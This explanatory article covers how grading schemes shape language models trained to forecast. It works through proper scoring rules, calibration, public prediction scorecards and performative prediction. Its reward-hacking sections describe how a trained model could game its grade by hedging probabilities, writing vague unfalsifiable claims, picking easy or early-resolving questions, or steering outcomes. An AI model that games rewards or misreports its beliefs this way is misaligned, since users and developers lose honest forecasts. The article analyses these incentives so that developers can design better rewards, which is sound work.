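# How the grading scheme changes what a trained forecasting model says

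## Forecasting models and the grades they are trained on

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. A language model can also forecast when given a question about the future and some news to read. For instance, it might estimate a 20 per cent chance that two governments will hold a meeting by the end of June. Researchers have tried this on elections, wars, economic figures and product launches, mostly with general-purpose models. Since 2025, a growing number of them have trained models specifically to forecast. They grade the model's forecasts against what happened, then adjust the model to make forecasts like the well-graded ones more common.

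In this kind of training, the model learns to increase its grade. Some grading schemes give the highest grade to an honest probability, while others grade a forecast that commits to very little just as high or higher. A developer who wants useful forecasts therefore has to work out which forecasts a scheme rewards before training starts.

### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question has an event, a deadline, and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. In 2026, Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, listed the question "Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?" To count, the meeting had to be in person and publicly acknowledged, with Trump physically present and negotiating for the United States. Remote talks and meetings with mediators did not count.

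That rule mattered a great deal because by the spring of 2026 the two countries were negotiating, apparently through intermediaries in Pakistan, and a looser question about whether they would "hold talks" might have had a different answer. Settling a question according to what happened is called resolution, and this question resolved No.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), adds the condition that a forecast is admissible only if it rests on information available before the forecast is made. This condition takes effort to enforce because most training and testing uses questions that have already resolved. If developers asked about next year instead, they would have to wait a year to grade the forecasts.

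### What a forecasting agent does

A forecasting agent is a language model, often with search tools, that outputs a probability or a claim about an event not yet known to it. A past event counts as unknown if it happened after the model's training text ends and the search tools return only pages from before the event. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reusable environment for forecasting such events, using 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. On each forecast date, the agent can search the articles published up to then, read any of them in full and run small programs for calculations. The software compares the agent's probabilities with the hidden outcome only after the agent has committed to them. The tools improved the scores of all twelve models, but every model still scored worse than the market's prices.

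*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the Iran question and includes the complete record of an agent working on it with a cutoff of June 11. The agent had three web searches and could open pages, subject to a filter that rejects anything containing information from after that date. It started at 0.15 because Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear deal. The filter blocked two of the pages it tried to open, its searches returned mostly old material, and it lowered its estimate to 0.08. Its last search then found an April Al Jazeera article about a nuclear agreement under negotiation, and it raised the estimate to 0.75. After reading a summary of the full article, it found only mediated talks and no announced meeting with Trump, so it lowered the estimate again and submitted 0.20.

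Afifi and colleagues graded that answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The agent scored (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, submitted 0.35 and scored 0.12. Traders had put the chance at 0.11, which would have scored about 0.01. If Trump had met the Iranians, the order would have been reversed, with Claude first and the traders last. One resolved question is weak evidence of who forecasts well, and such grades become informative only over many questions.

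### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by grading its outputs. The model produces an output, such as a forecast, and a formula or a judge gives that output a number called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's internal settings so that outputs with a high reward become more likely.

1. The model answers the same question several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers differ in what they search for, how they argue and which probability they end on.
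2. The developer's records supply the resolution.
3. A formula turns each answer and the resolution into a reward. The negative of the Brier score is a common choice, since a reward has to be higher for better answers.
4. The algorithm makes the better-graded answers more likely and the worse-graded ones less likely, and the cycle starts again with new questions.

"Better" needs a point of comparison. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the algorithm behind much of this work, takes the average reward of the answers to that one question. An answer above the average gains probability and an answer below it loses some. Here is an invented case with four answers and the negative Brier score as the reward:

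| Probability given | Reward if No | Compared with average | Reward if Yes | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.81 | −0.32 |
| 0.20 | −0.04 | +0.13 | −0.64 | −0.15 |
| 0.35 | −0.12 | +0.04 | −0.42 | +0.07 |
| 0.70 | −0.49 | −0.32 | −0.09 | +0.40 |

After a No, training pushes the model towards answering 0.10 and away from 0.70. After a Yes, it pushes the other way, and harder. Nobody knows the correct probability, so the model learns from the outcomes of many similar questions. If about one such event in five happens, the pushes balance near 0.20. This is because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. With another formula, the pushes could balance somewhere else.

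The training update also applies to everything the model wrote before its final probability. Afifi and colleagues rewarded only the submitted probability, with a fixed lower reward for runs that ended without one, yet their agent's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question over the course of training. They interpret this as discipline, because the trained agent stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing. The agent may also have searched less in order to finish on time, since the untrained model submitted an answer on only 79 per cent of questions and the trained one on nearly all.

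### An early example

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, first released in May 2025, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a forecaster in this way. They started with an openly available model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which was small even then. They trained it on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and put news headlines from before that date into the prompt. The model did no searching of its own. It reasoned in writing, ended with a single probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It saw the questions in chronological order, each only once so that it could not memorize the outcomes. In a further experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

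The test consisted of 1,265 later questions. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25. The model scored 0.215 before training and 0.190 after it, while o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, scored 0.202. Market prices did much better, at 0.151. The model also became better calibrated after training. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

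The best result came from ReMax, an algorithm related to GRPO that compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of the group's average. This result used a larger question set and combined seven forecasts per question. A modified GRPO came close, at 0.192. ReMax had reached 0.199 with the original 10,000 questions and no combining. Because the larger question set and the combining were introduced together, it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

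By late 2026 developers were training much larger models, and training them to search as well as to judge. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March of that year, describes how the forecasting company Mantic raised an open model with 120 billion parameters from well below the leading general models to marginally above them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a single model to find evidence and report probabilities at several dates before each event resolved, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (Many of their questions have more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the errors on all of them, which is why the numbers are so much higher.)

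Afifi and colleagues' trained agent scored 0.254 (lower is better) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, which is practically a tie, though they present their agent as ahead of every frontier model they tested. Both scores are slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The questions were hard, chosen because the market was undecided, but the market itself scored 0.189.

The strongest AI forecasters are now about level with the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots in the Summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but by a margin far too small to be significant. This result doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, however. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), systems at this level are usually specialised AIs with forecasting harnesses, software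 that organises the searching and combines the answers, and general-purpose models are only about six months behind them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. A model can do this without any intent to cheat, if some answers earn a higher grade without serving that purpose and the model happens to give them.

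Suppose a research group publishes thirty predictions every January. In December it marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, and it reports hits and partials together as successes, so a half-right prediction counts as much as a right one. This does little damage when people write the predictions, because thirty marks a year are too few for them to learn which wordings get better marks. They also have reputations to protect, and a reader who doubts the success rate can look at the predictions and see how bold they were.

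When the same scheme supplies the reward in training, even a small advantage for one kind of phrasing can matter, because so many answers are graded. The run by Afifi and colleagues lasted only 33 rounds, but each round had 64 questions with eight answers apiece, which makes nearly 17,000 graded answers. The longest runs by Turtel and colleagues went through more than 100,000 questions. If a vague answer is graded "partial" where a more precise one would have been graded a miss, training slightly reinforces the vague phrasing each time, and the effect adds up over thousands of answers.

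GRPO's group comparison is well suited to finding an advantage that comes from phrasing. All the answers in a group concern the same question, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. If several of them also rest on the same evidence and judgement, their grades can differ only because of their wording. Training can reinforce only what the model already produces sometimes, so a loophole that never appears among the sampled answers stays unused. But vague and cautious phrasing is common in the human writing that language models learn from, so some of the sampled answers are likely to contain it.

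### Answering questions and writing claims

How an agent can exploit its grade depends on what it gets to choose. Some agents, including all the trained systems described above, give a probability for a question that somebody else has set. The wording, deadline and settlement rule are fixed before the agent starts, so once it has finished its research, it controls only the probability. If the grade is faulty, the agent's probabilities will be systematically too cautious or too extreme.

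Other agents write their own claims, as a human analyst does in a report on the year ahead. They choose the event, the wording and the date, and often the number of claims. Xu and colleagues exclude narrative commentary without a scorable forecast from their survey. An agent that writes its own claims can drift towards such commentary and still receive grades if the grader is lenient enough.

The Iran question can illustrate the distortions to watch for. Both kinds of agent can hedge, which means reporting something other than their belief, usually something safer, because it earns a better grade. An agent whose evidence supports 10 per cent might answer 30 if the scheme penalises confident errors too heavily, or write that a meeting "may yet happen" if that wording can never be graded as a miss.

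Vagueness is an option mainly for the agent that writes its own claims. Almost nothing that could happen by the end of June would contradict the claim "Relations between Washington and Tehran will remain tense, with diplomacy still possible," so a grader can mark it correct whatever happens. The agent can still be sincere in making such a claim, and may even be certain of it.

An agent can earn quick reward by making safe claims that resolve early. Asked for forecasts about the summer, it might write that no meeting will take place by Friday. That claim is nearly certain and earns its reward within days, while a riskier claim about August stays ungraded. If the scheme gives an "on track" verdict to claims whose deadline has not yet passed, the agent can instead choose a distant deadline and collect credit long before anyone finds out whether the claim was true.

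## What makes a score reward honest probabilities

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that a weather forecaster could either ignore the grading system or choose his forecasts to suit it, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Playing the system was tempting because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the grade than to predict the weather. Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities, and that the Weather Bureau grade these with a formula that gives forecasters no reason to misstate what they think.

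Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports the probability r. The expected score is the average of the scores that r would get if the event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by p and 1 − p. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a better expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. A rule that gives every forecast ten points is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports get the same score.

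*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) cites a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein for the definition, and uses a different term, "consistent", for scores that suit forecasts of a single value or category. Honesty here means only that the report matches the belief, so a badly informed forecaster can be honest and still score badly.

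### The Brier score and the log score

Under the Brier score, a report of r costs (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster controls only r, which appears only in the last term. That term is a square, so it is never negative and is zero only when r = p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. The other term, p(1 − p), is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects because the event is uncertain. Its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5.

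An agent that believes an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening expects a loss of 0.16 if it reports 20 per cent, 0.17 if it reports 10 and 0.25 if it reports 50. Small misstatements increase the expected loss very little, and reporting 21 per cent instead of 20 adds only 0.0001.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. Its expected value is

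p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

The best report is the r that maximizes this expression, whose slope as r changes is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). The slope is zero when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which simplifies to r = p. It is positive for smaller r and negative for larger r, so the honest report is the only maximum, and the log score is strictly proper too.

### A rule that fails

A simpler rule would score a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. A forecast of 80 per cent would score 0.8 after a Yes and 0.2 after a No. This rule rewards exaggeration, even though it gives higher scores to forecasts closer to the outcome. If the probability of a Yes is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). Its slope in r is 2p − 1, which doesn't depend on r, so the best report is 100 per cent when p is above one half and zero when p is below it.

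Here is what three rules offer a forecaster who believes 60 per cent:

| Report | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | minus infinity |

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the same faulty rule with a fair die. A forecaster who gives the honest 17 per cent chance of rolling a six scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5 per cent scores 0.80. Gneiting and Raftery call the version for continuous quantities the linear score, and show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". A model trained on such a rule would move towards answering 0 or 100 per cent to every question, and its users could no longer tell a 55 per cent chance from a 95 per cent one.

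Another common measure is the success rate, which is how often the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens. If a forecaster believes an event has a 60 per cent chance, every report above 50 per cent has the same expected score of 0.60. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. It doesn't push a model to exaggerate, but it gives the model no reason to report 60 per cent rather than 99.

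### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one construction produces them all. For any given report, such as 60 per cent, the expected score is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. The forecaster's belief sets the weights, so plotting expected score against belief gives a straight line. Each possible report has its own line, and the rule is proper if, at each belief, no line is higher than the one for the honest report.

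The upper edge of a set of straight lines always curves upwards, like a hanging chain, or has straight stretches. Mathematicians call such a curve convex. So under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of belief. The construction also runs in the other direction. Draw any convex curve G and take its tangent at the point r. The height of the tangent at p = 1 is the score for a Yes, and its height at p = 0 is the score for a No:

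S(r, Yes) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, No) = G(r) − rG′(r)

G′ is the slope of the curve. With G(p) = −p(1 − p), these formulas give −(1 − r)² and −r², the negative Brier score. With G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), they give the log score. If the curve has a straight stretch, the reports along it share a tangent, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general characterisation of proper scoring rules in 1956, for questions with a finite number of outcomes. Savage based a theory of subjective probability on this result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

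Because of convexity, searching for evidence never worsens an agent's expected score under a proper rule, and under a strictly proper rule it improves the expected score whenever the evidence changes the agent's belief. For example, an agent with no idea either way reports 50 per cent and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If a search will leave it believing either 25 or 75 per cent, with equal chances, its expected loss after the search is 0.19 in both cases.

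The size of that improvement depends on the rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares rewards that all have the same best report. Training with such rewards can still differ as the model learns to give that report.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure this, analysts usually sort forecasts into groups by stated probability. In each group they take the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group.

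Brier published an early table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7 per cent of the time when the stated chance of rain was below 20 per cent, and half the time when the stated chance was 80 per cent or more. Rain became more common as the stated chance rose, so the forecasts were informative, but the high ones were much too high.

Calibration error is a poor reward on its own because a forecaster who knows that it rains on 30 per cent of days can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30 per cent every day. Brier wrote that a good match between forecasts and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. The useful ones are mostly near 0 or 100 per cent, provided they are right.

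In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these qualities within the Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a group and that group's frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, so higher is better. This is Murphy's use of the term and is unrelated to resolving a question. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the events.

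Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about whether events will happen. It gives a probability of 20 per cent for 60 of the events, and 6 of those happen. It gives 70 per cent for the other 40, and 24 of those happen. The observed frequency is therefore 10 per cent in the first group, 60 per cent in the second and 30 per cent overall.

- Reliability is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01.
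- Resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06.
- Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.16, the same as the average of the 100 squared errors. The next table sets this agent beside two others on the same questions:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% or 70% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
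| Same groups, but says 10% or 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The forecaster who always says 30 per cent ties for first place on calibration error but comes last on the Brier score, because the answers never separate likely events from unlikely ones. The split of the Brier score into components is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical, as they are here, and only approximate when a group covers a range of probabilities.

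### Risk and prizes

The proofs of propriety assume that the forecaster tries to maximise the expected score, answers a question somebody else chose, and cannot influence the event. They also assume that the grader knows what happened.

Many people dislike risk, so they don't always maximise their expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. The payment is 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability of success and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An analyst who believes 75 per cent and reports it receives 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50 per cent pays 75 either way. A cautious enough analyst will prefer the certain payment and report 50 per cent.

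If the investor knows how the analyst values money, she can adjust the payments so that honest reporting is again the analyst's best choice. If she doesn't know, she can use the score as the analyst's chance of winning a fixed prize. Paying money directly for the score wouldn't solve the problem. Liu and Saona prove that, for the kind of risk aversion they study, an investor using a payment rule that works for every degree of it can learn little more than which outcome the analyst thinks more likely.

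Plain reinforcement learning trains a model to increase its average reward, so a model trained on the negative Brier score is like an analyst who doesn't mind risk. The incentive to misreport probabilities returns if a developer converts the scores into something else before using them as rewards. Metaculus, for example, divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring makes one very high total worth more than two moderate ones, so exaggerating probabilities can raise a forecaster's expected prize in a short tournament. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

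### Choosing easy questions

An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.24 on a question with a 60 per cent chance and about 0.05 on one with a 95 per cent chance. An agent that may skip questions can therefore improve its average by answering only the easy ones, without misstating any probabilities. An agent that writes its own claims has even more opportunities to do this.

Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only if they come from exactly the same questions. Afifi and colleagues' agent scored 0.254 and Turtel and colleagues' model scored 0.190, but by that standard, these scores don't show which is the better forecaster.

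A grader can correct for a question's difficulty by subtracting someone else's score on the same question. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the other forecasters. Their scores don't depend on the forecaster's report, so reporting honest probabilities still gives the best expected score.

Dividing is riskier because it can reward a forecaster for misreporting. Meteorologists often use a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by that of a reference forecast. Suppose the reference forecast is 30 per cent and the forecaster agrees with it. On a single question, reporting 30 per cent earns a skill score of zero whatever happens. Reporting 7 per cent earns 0.95 after a No and −0.77 after a Yes, which averages 0.43 if the chance of a Yes is 30 per cent. The lower report does better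 because dividing by the reference's error gives a No far more weight than a Yes.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy found that the gain from hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, because the scores are averaged before dividing once by the reference forecast's score. If a developer instead computes a skill score for each question and uses it as the reward, the gain from hedging does not shrink in this way.

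### Forecasts that change the outcome

McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most later work makes the same assumption. But a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers to another road, and a forecast of falling share prices can make people sell. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that it occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

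A forecaster whose forecasts influence the event has some control over the p(1 − p) term in the expected Brier loss. If a forecast can make the event more predictable, that term shrinks, and the reduction may exceed the penalty for a slightly wrong probability.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the prediction and decide whether to withdraw their money. A prediction is honest here if it is still correct after readers have reacted to it. In this example, the three honest predictions are 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

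With the given formula for how readers react, none of the three is the best report under the Brier score. Reporting a 100 per cent chance of a run is better, because it raises the real chance to about 95 per cent and so has an expected loss of 0.054. Reporting 10 per cent, which would probably leave the bank standing, has an expected loss of 0.09.

Even when there is only one honest answer, another report can score better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper rule. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. The simulations use a toy setting with an idealised forecaster who knows exactly how people will react, so they don't indicate how large a real system's errors would be.

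*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a case where the real probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If it moves a quarter of the way, and would have been 70 per cent without a forecast, the report with the best expected Brier score is 80 per cent, but the real probability ends up at 72.5 per cent. In this model, the incentive to misreport disappears only if the probability without a forecast is exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

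For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules that make the report with the best expected score as close to honest as desired, as long as the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan suggests combining a fixed payment with audits and penalties for misreporting. An auditor would need some idea of the true probability, however, and Chan doubts that the scheme carries over to algorithms.

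Another approach is to ask the forecaster what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. This removes the forecast's influence on the event if the forecast affects it only through the response, but the forecaster can still have an incentive to mislead. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two options, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and the other with 25 per cent. The decision-maker takes whichever option the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first option and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker takes the second, so the false claim is never tested and the expected loss falls to 0.19.

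Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this in general. They propose two ways round it:

- Pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small proper score for the option taken. The proper score has to be small enough that it never pays to steer the decision-maker towards a worse option.
- Collect several outcomes for each option, and use them to estimate how far the forecast is from the real frequency. This takes out the part of the loss that rewards steering towards predictable events.

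*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores two or more forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what the others lose. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable option, since that makes the task easier for everyone. In small experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes even where the environment rewarded it.

Training on questions that have already resolved avoids the problem, because the model's forecasts can't change past events. The problem can arise if a developer publishes a model's forecasts and then trains on what happened next. Even then, the result depends largely on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeatedly retraining on the observed outcomes, and treating them as fixed in each round, leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts.

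### Errors in the outcome

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a proper scoring rule needs the true outcome as an input. If the grader sometimes gets the outcome wrong, a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that the grader will record a Yes.

Suppose a grader records the wrong outcome 5 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is Yes or No. An agent that believes an event has a 2 per cent chance should report 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7 per cent. If it believes the chance is 60 per cent, it should report 59 per cent. Grading errors therefore do the most damage to forecasts of rare events, where nearly all the recorded Yeses may be mistakes.

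The same thing happens if the grader applies a different rule from the one in the question. In the Iran example, a grader who counted mediated talks as a meeting would train the agent to forecast talks, even if the question carefully defined a meeting.

If the error rates are known and constant, a developer can undo the distortion. With 5 per cent errors in both directions, the developer can recover the agent's belief by subtracting 0.05 from its report and dividing the result by 0.9. This correction fails if the agent can affect the errors, for instance by wording a claim so that a lenient judge will accept it.

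## Working out what a categorical scorecard pays for

A proper scoring rule needs a probability, but most published predictions don't include one. People usually grade such predictions with a categorical scorecard, giving each prediction a verdict such as hit, partial or miss and then counting the verdicts. The resulting success rate depends heavily on how the grader counts the intermediate verdicts.

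The three scorecards below record people's predictions, and nobody designed them as training rewards. They are still a useful place to start, because a developer who needs a grader for written claims could easily copy one.

### Three public scorecards

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of artificial intelligence, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The report publishes two success rates, 48 per cent counting only hits and 57 per cent counting each partial as half a hit. Counting partials as full hits would give 67 per cent.

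| Predictions from | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit | Partials as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years since 2018 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 predictions produced fewer hits than those of any other year, but the last column shows no change from the two years before because it combines verdicts of different quality.

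The authors define a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right" but failed a specific condition, for example if the event was smaller or larger than predicted, or a different company led the trend. They acknowledge that they grade themselves and that grading takes judgement, and they tell readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". They justify each verdict in one line so that readers can dispute it. They also argue that 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark for their record, because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition.

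State of AI Report is strict about dates when it grades its predictions. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019 and kept that grade, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. It is looser about which predictions it advertises. *The Calls We Got Right* lists a predicted backlash against data centres among the strongest calls, while noting that the grade was only a partial because the forecast also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results.

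The second scorecard concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might develop through 2027. An independent online tracker follows 53 of its predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Only 26 per cent were confirmed, but the tracker's headline figure was 51 per cent because it counted every prediction that was "confirmed, ahead, or on track". Leaving out the 22 predictions listed as emerging or not yet testable would raise that figure to 87 per cent.

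Leaving a claim out has the same effect on the rate as giving it the average grade of the remaining claims. Each of those 22 predictions would therefore count as 0.87 of a success before anyone knew how it turned out. This timing problem needs its own remedies. The tracker also has no status for a wrong prediction, and the worst is "behind". Its maintainer defends each status by publishing the evidence for and against it and what would change it, and requires explicit evidence before moving a prediction beyond "emerging".

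The scenario's authors graded its 2025 predictions themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but found most of the qualitative predictions on pace. The scenario predicted that AI models would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. It also described AI agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which the authors graded as "broadly accurate".

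Both grades may be fair, since a general picture can be right even when the numbers are wrong. But a grader has much less room to be generous with a number. The authors themselves say that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true when they published it and was "an easy one".

The third and best-known scorecard is Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and combined the first two groups to get 86 per cent. Others then quoted that figure as a plain accuracy rate. Luu's review of futurists' records cites an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that calls it "stunning".

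Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or a few years. He argues that the book gave its dates by decade, and that his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. His example is a $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. If a computer first passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but he thinks his view of the future would still be essentially correct.

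That defence is reasonable if the question is who understood the general direction of technology. It is weaker for anyone who had to act on the dates, and Kurzweil writes in the same essay that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. The State of AI Report would have graded such a prediction a miss.

Outside assessors gave Kurzweil much lower marks. Armstrong (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013) asked nine volunteers to grade predictions from the same book on a five-point scale. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong considered Kurzweil a very poor judge of his own record but still an acceptable forecaster, because many of the predictions were far more specific than a coin flip.

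The volunteers may have known less than Kurzweil about recent products and read him less charitably. They also graded a different list. Armstrong divided the book into 172 predictions, and Kurzweil divided it into 147. An earlier tally by Kurzweil, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), had 108 predictions and a success rate of 94 per cent. How the book is divided can change the success rate. One volunteer pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and had added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two predictions, and the volunteer marked the first false and the second true.

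### Finding the best response

A developer can work out in advance what a scorecard would reward if it were used in training. The calculation takes four steps:

1. List the verdicts and the points each one earns, including any verdict that takes a claim out of the total.
2. List the outputs the agent could give, including evasive ones.
3. For each output, estimate the probability of each verdict, given what the agent believes about the event and about the grader.
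4. Multiply the probabilities by the points and add them up. The output with the highest total is the best response.

Suppose an agent has to write a claim about the chip industry. After some research, it could write that one named company will buy another by December for at least $10 billion. If the sale goes through at a lower price, the grader will call that a partial. It could also write that "the industry will move towards consolidation", and the grader will nearly always find something that partly fits. Here are some invented probabilities for the verdicts, with the expected grade under three ways of counting:

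| Claim | Hit | Partial | Miss | Hits only | Half credit | Partials as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Vague | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With half credit for partials, for example, the bold claim scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The agent has the same evidence whichever claim it writes. If only hits count, the bold claim, which names the companies, scores higher. The vague claim scores slightly higher with half credit, and much higher if partials count as hits.

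The developer can also find the credit at which the preference changes. If a partial earns c points, the bold claim earns 0.3 + 0.2c on average and the vague one 0.1 + 0.8c. These are equal when c is one third, so any higher credit favours the vague claim. For other probabilities, the break-even credit is the difference in the chance of a hit divided by the difference in the chance of a partial.

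Penalising misses doesn't necessarily help. A scheme with +1 for a hit, 0 for a partial and −1 for a miss becomes half credit if you add one point to every grade and then halve them all, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0. If the agent has to make a fixed number of claims, such changes never affect which claim is best, so the scheme is no stricter than half credit even though a partial earns nothing.

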